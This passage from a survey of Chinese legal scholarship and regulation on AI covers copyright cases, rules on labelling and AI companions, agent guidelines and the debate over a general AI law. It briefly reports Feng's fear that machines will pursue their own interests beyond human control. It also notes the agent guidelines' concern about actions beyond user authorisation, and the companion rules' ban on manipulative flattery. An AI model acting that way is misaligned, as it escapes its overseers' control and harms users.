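Unlike Hu, Feng also warns about machines trained under capitalism. Machines have obeyed orders so far, he says, but the people who train them live in a society whose first principle is self-interest. Machines that absorb this principle will pursue their own interests, like the "rational" actors in economics textbooks, and Feng calls this the beginning of humanity's destruction. He expects machines that become conscious to develop in ways humans cannot control, perhaps keeping people as pets.

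Feng's remedy is also more drastic than letting users move their data. He contrasts a future of corporate monopoly with one in which the state nationalises data and plays a large part in making the rules. He thinks the second could lead to communism, because better computation might make a planned economy work. Mishra, who reviewed Feng's 2018 book *I am Alpha*, reports that it expresses the same hope, that the state will own the AI, machines will do the labour and everyone will share the proceeds. Mishra finds this naively optimistic.

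Feng's fear would come true only if machines acquired aims that their owners could not override. Finding the company behind a system would then no longer reveal who was in control, and Hu's method would lose its starting point. Feng's remedy depends on a separate assumption, that the dangerous aims come from the market. If a machine could pick up unwelcome aims from any kind of training, a ministry that owned it would face the same problem as a company.

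### Who cites Hu

Yu is the only author here documented as drawing on Hu's work, and does so only slightly. Yu cites "Beyond Code", Hu's early 2018 article about control and production moving from cyberspace into the physical world, in a footnote. The footnote accompanies a passage on how data, online accounts and scoring systems let machines track and evaluate people continuously. Yu uses Hu's account of control there but does not discuss either of his AI essays or the continuity claim.

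Ma, Liu and Feng Jie do not cite Hu. Ma and Feng Jie both cite a 2017 article by Wu Handong, an intellectual property scholar who denied that robots were legal subjects, so participants in the personhood debate had a sceptic other than Hu to argue with. The lack of citations to Hu is weak evidence that anyone rejected his argument. Yu's article and Hu's second essay came out at about the same time, and Ma's article followed within months.

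In *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓* ("The foundation and expansion of digital law research in China"), Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024) survey the field from 2018 to 2023. They treat Liu's charge of an academic bubble as a criticism that scholars still have to answer. They cite Hu once, for a 2022 article on how property rights in data arise, and place it among the civil law debates on data ownership rather than with the work on AI.

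## The continuity claim tested on later Chinese rules and cases

Chinese courts and regulators have had to decide AI disputes without waiting for legal scholars to agree. Each time, they had to take a rule from internet law, borrow one from older law or write a new one, so their decisions can be used to test the continuity claim. Hu made his argument before any of these decisions existed, and the conclusions drawn from them here are not his. The test is imperfect because officials in a hurry may apply an old rule to a new problem only because they have nothing better.

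The claim also has two parts: that AI does not create a wholly new set of legal problems, and that its problems are those of internet platforms. A court that settled an AI dispute with the ordinary law of traffic accidents would support only the first.

### A picture made with Stable Diffusion

On 24 February 2023 a user named Li used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, to make a close-up of a young woman at dusk in the style of a photograph. Li chose the model, wrote prompts for what to include and negative prompts for what to exclude, set the parameters, and posted the result on the social network Xiaohongshu. A few days later a blogger used the picture to illustrate an article, without the watermark and without naming a source. Li sued for an apology and damages.

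The court handled this as a copyright case. The Beijing Internet Court (2025) recounts in *涉人工智能典型案例* ("Typical cases involving artificial intelligence") that it asked whether the picture was an intellectual achievement and whether it was original. It found that the picture was an intellectual achievement because Li had put in intellectual effort from the first idea to the final choice of image. It found the picture original because it differed recognisably from earlier works and Li's arrangements and corrections showed personal taste and judgement. The model could not be the author, because the Copyright Law allows only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations to be authors. Li was therefore the author and won the apology and damages. Neither side appealed.

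During the hearing, changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture. This shows that the result depends on what the user does, but it is weaker evidence of authorship than it looks, since a gambler who picks another number also gets another result. Li's repeated adjustment and final selection are better evidence because they resemble what a photographer does with a long series of shots.

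The ruling supports only the first part of the continuity claim. The court took its main rule from a statute that China first passed in 1990, and the only internet-specific element was the right the blogger infringed, to make a work available online. No platform was a party to the dispute. The judges did not need to decide whether a machine has a will, because the statute's list of authors already excluded machines. A supporter of the electronic person could reply that lawmakers can add machines to the list.

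Another case in the court's collection is closer to Hu's subject. Yin, a voice actor, had recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave them to a software firm, which used one to build a text-to-speech product and sold it through a cloud service. The court held that Yin's legal interest in a recognisable voice extends to an AI imitation of it, and that copyright in the recordings did not include the power to license such an imitation. It ordered both companies to pay damages. The court took the rule from the older law of personality rights, but the dispute was over who controls an input to production, which is the question Hu starts from.

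### Who answers when a model copies

Copyright owners have more reason to sue the company that runs a generative service than to sue any single user. Xiong would apply the "safe harbour" rules for platforms to these companies. Those rules normally protect a host or search engine that did not know of its users' infringements and acted when notified. China's rules follow an American statute that lists four services (carrying data, storing it temporarily, hosting it for users and linking to it) but does not list generating a new picture.

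Xiong would fill the gap with two analogies. A generative service resembles a host because developers collect and store material to train a model. It resembles a search engine because the company cannot know what users will type or check every result in advance. Xiong argues that courts should not presume the company ought to have known about infringement unless it steers users towards infringing prompts. Xiong adds that American courts extended the hosting rules in this way to cover file-sharing, online shopping and video sites. The European Union also kept hosting as its starting point when it gave large content-sharing platforms heavier duties in 2019.

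The analogy is weaker on what the company must do to stop repeated copying. A video site can take a digital fingerprint of a film and block matching uploads, but a generative model makes a slightly different picture each time, so there is nothing to match. Developers also often cannot tell which training material caused a resemblance. Xiong therefore rejects any duty to adjust the model in advance, and supports changing its parameters only when copying has already proved repeatable. Xiong also wants the company to label disputed output and let users contest a copyright owner's notice. However, if nobody can trace why a model copies, it is unclear how engineers would find the parameters to change.

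Chinese courts have not agreed on the company's legal position. The Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable because it lacked a complaints channel, risk warnings and conspicuous labels and had not done enough to prevent similar pictures. Xiong reads this ruling as treating the company as a content supplier. The Hangzhou Internet Court said that a platform has no automatic duty to review prompts and output beforehand and can be liable for assisting an infringement only if it is at fault. A higher court upheld the Hangzhou ruling.

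Regulators contributed to the confusion. The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* define the companies as service providers but give them the responsibilities of a "producer" of online content. "Producer" comes from 2020 internet rules, where it covers anyone who makes, copies or publishes content. The label is old, but it treats a company that answers a prompt as if it had written a post. Xiong would keep the label out of copyright cases because the measures serve public order and do not settle private claims.

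Xiong's analogies to internet law also differ from Hu's view, because they depend on the company being passive, whereas Hu thought that most platforms had stopped being neutral long ago. A Beijing ruling on an expense-tracking app supports Hu. The app let users create "AI companions", and many users gave theirs the name and photographs of a celebrity named He. The company's software sorted these characters by relationship, recommended them to other users, and sent flirtatious lines and picture messages during chats. Although users had supplied the photographs, the court held that the company had organised and encouraged the creation of the characters through its rules and algorithms, so it was no longer a neutral technical service and was liable as a content provider.

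Both arguments come from internet law, so a judge can use the continuity claim to decide which body of law to consult, but not who should win. That law may soon change, because China's yearly plan for intellectual property, *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), calls for faster revision of the regulation that contains the safe harbour.

### Identity checks, content moderation and labels

Administrative rules provide the strongest support for the claim. In *State, society, and market* (2025), Chen and Xu argue that Chinese authorities adapted existing tools to AI, including the identity checks and content moderation they had built for the internet. Their two cases are content regulation and the protection of minors, where earlier anti-addiction systems targeted video games. But they define AI governance broadly enough to include internet platforms, so some of the continuity they find follows from the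 definition.

The rules themselves are better evidence. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"), start with the provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These covered software that ranks search results, personalises feeds, dispatches workers or generates content. The same provisions therefore applied to generative software and ride-hailing dispatch months before ChatGPT appeared. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to file them with the authorities and assess their security. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies could no longer use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices, a practice Hu had warned about.

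Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and synthetic voices, followed in January 2023, and the generative AI measures in August 2023. The legal guide Legal 500 still lists all three among China's main AI regulations in 2026, along with labelling rules that have applied since September 2025. Services must mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's hidden data, and app stores and content distribution platforms must check the labels. These rules again rely on intermediaries for enforcement, as Hu described with internet providers in 2011.

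A small lawsuit shows how a familiar dispute looks when software moderates the platform. A user named Tang posted about two hundred characters of advice on holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform's detection software classified the post as unlabelled AI writing, so the company hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI and sued for breach of contract.

The Beijing Internet Court accepted that the company could check posts under its user agreement. The court would normally expect an author to produce drafts or source files, but people don't keep drafts of spontaneous answers. Because the company controlled both the detector and the decision, it had to give a reasonable explanation. It offered only its algorithm's filing record, which the court could not connect to the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious human emotion, a standard the court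 found unscientific. The company had to restore the post and delete the violation from its records.

Du Dongjin's 2007 suit was also a contract dispute, and Shanghai Telecom kept its blocking mechanism secret. Tang's case raises the same problem of a company's hidden control over what a user can do online, but the court now expects some account of how that control works. The 2022 rules had already required companies to explain algorithmic decisions that seriously affect users. Hu's 2019 complaint that regulators seldom examined how algorithms worked no longer describes Chinese law, although filing an algorithm is not the same as explaining it.

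### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for lasting, emotionally intense conversation, often in the role of a partner, friend or relative. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh 2026) puts the Chinese market at roughly 50 billion yuan in 2025. It also describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei who fell in love with an AI character, talked to it for ten hours a day and wrote it letters by hand. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for such services, which have been in force since 15 July.

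The final rules cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025 was broader because it didn't require the emotional interaction to be sustained. The boundary remains vague, and companies have had to work out for themselves when a friendly assistant counts as a companion.

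Many of the requirements are familiar. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), cites the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information as its basis. Providers must register users and collect their ages, file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, and undergo a security assessment on launch or once they reach a million registered users. App stores must check that providers have complied. Users may copy or delete their chat histories, which gives them a little of the control over data that Hu wanted, but competing services don't have to accept the copies.

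The core duties are harder to find in earlier internet law. Providers may not flatter users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, nor manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They may not make replacing human company a goal of the service or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving.

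Commentators differ on how new this is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that even the draft moved well beyond China's early concern with AI's effect on internet content controls. According to Roeingh, the central change is that the ban on flattery concerns a pattern in the system's behaviour rather than any particular harmful sentence. A moderator could approve every message in a chat and still miss the dependence that the messages produce together.

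A defender of the continuity claim can answer that internet law already dealt with addiction. China had anti-addiction systems for games, and the 2022 rules required companies to check that their algorithms did not induce addiction. The commercial motive is also old. One 18-year-old spent 7,000 yuan in four months on outfits for an AI boyfriend, and the company that profits from such an attachment can end it at will. When the later rules took effect, Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion service immediately. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app. Some users publicly mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives.

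But ownership does not explain the whole problem. Suppose a charity offered the same companion for free, took no data and promised never to close it. A lonely user might depend on it even more. Hu's questions about profit and control would have reassuring answers, but the harm that regulators fear would remain. A game can also be addictive without a greedy owner, but it does not tell the player that it loves them and then adapt to the reply. The rule combines procedures from internet law with a new central prohibition.

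The penalties partly fit Hu's account of liability. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, and a large company could easily treat that as a cost of business. The power to suspend a service is a much greater threat and helps explain the closures. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of anthropomorphic AI services and how to achieve it"), object that the rules do not make clear enough whom they regulate. Dong and Wang would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers and consider a user's mental condition when identifying vulnerable people.

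### The debate over a general AI law

China has so far regulated AI through separate rules for particular services rather than a single statute governing the whole subject. A group of Chinese law professors published a draft of a general AI law in March 2024, and the American research centre CSET (2024) had the draft translated. In its plan for that year, the State Council envisaged sending an AI bill to the legislature, but the government has not published one.

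Mei argues that a unified statute for a new field has to offer something both new and systematic, and thinks conditions are not yet fully ready for one. In Mei's view, lawmakers have not finished changing how they think, and law can respond to technology only slowly and within limits. Ideas such as transparency, accountability and explainability do not yet form a coherent theory, because nobody has opened the "black box" of deep learning. Mei nevertheless thinks a future law could properly address the relationship between people and machines, provided that lawmakers drop the illusion that AI is conscious. Mei holds that humans should direct this relationship and that machines should not pass for people. The companion rules suggest that regulators can start to address the relationship before a coherent theory exists.

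In *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), published in the June issue of *二十一世紀* (*Twenty-First Century*), Sun Xiaoxia (2026) objects to laws built around lists of risks. Sun argues that people fear bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and runaway superintelligence as though they must all happen together, although several risks are less likely to occur jointly than any one alone. Sun splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, into *neng* (what a system can do) and *zhi* (how well it understands, judges and corrects itself). Danger arises when a system is powerful but has poor judgment. How much this matters depends on the task, so a capable but opaque model may be acceptable in a game and not in a hospital.

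Sun would therefore match regulation to capability, cognition and task. Courts and schools would put human judgement before efficiency. Systems used in medicine and driving would have to meet strict standards of both action and judgement. Media and industry could favour efficiency within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection. Sun concedes that nobody can directly verify a machine's understanding, so regulators would have to infer it from performance, which the theory tries to keep separate from understanding. The scheme also leaves out ownership. A diagnostic program would face the same rules whether a hospital ran its own copy or every hospital in the country depended on one supplier, a difference that Hu would put first.

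Sun takes the conventional view that responsibility should rest mainly with developers, deployers and users. In Sun's account, any limited personhood for highly autonomous systems would serve only to allocate liability.

Officials increasingly support an AI statute but have not set a timetable. In December 2025 the government adviser Shi Jianzhong called in the official newspaper *Legal Daily* for progress on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). In March 2026 the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, and one of its members, Xu Anbiao, told *Global Times* (环球时报, 2026) that balancing regulation and protection was a global problem. The vice minister of justice Wu Zeng later promised faster work on comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development", the news site Huanqiu (2026)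 reported.

The 20 April 2026 version of the standing committee's plan is more cautious. It lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, and AI is in neither group (全国人大常委会, 2026). AI legislation is among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft promptly and the committee will consider as circumstances allow. China had thus committed to preparing AI legislation but not to passing a general law by any date.

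### AI agents that act on their own

An AI agent carries out a task by making a series of its own decisions. For example, it might compare hotels, choose one and pay for it. On 8 May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on agents, which name 19 uses in fields from scientific research to public services, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Their definition of an agent requires autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

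The official approach favours continuity. In the translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines call for governance that connects smoothly with existing policies and regulations. But the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) attributes the risks of privacy leaks, actions beyond what the user authorised, and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. Privacy is an old platform problem, whereas loss of control concerns the machine's conduct and would worry its owner as much as its user.

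A phone assistant that works across other companies' apps raises the same kind of dispute as the one between Huawei and Tencent, and Hu's advice about fair agreements and portable data still applies. If the assistant books a non-refundable hotel room that the user did not want, a court could ask who set the spending limit and whether the company had warned the user. The law on human agents who exceed their instructions would help, and neither case requires the assistant to be a legal person.

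The harder case involves several agents from different companies. One finds a hotel, another negotiates the price and a third pays, each within its permissions, and together they reach a result that nobody chose. A court could still make one of the companies pay, but it would be assigning a risk rather than identifying the company that had been in control. Li Zhi and Chen Yingying (2025), in *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* ("Cooperative governance of data privacy risks from embodied agents"), argue that automatic and autonomous decision-making bring different kinds of risk. Writing about agents with physical bodies, such as service robots, they warn that it may become hard to hold anyone responsible.

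Chinese policy is encouraging this kind of cooperation. The guidelines support research on collaboration among groups of agents and promote a common protocol for connecting them. They also call for tools to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions, so officials do not assume that identifying the responsible company will be enough. The State Council wants use of smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027. If agents from many firms traded directly with one another, no single platform would set the terms, and Hu's own theory would lead him to expect new law.
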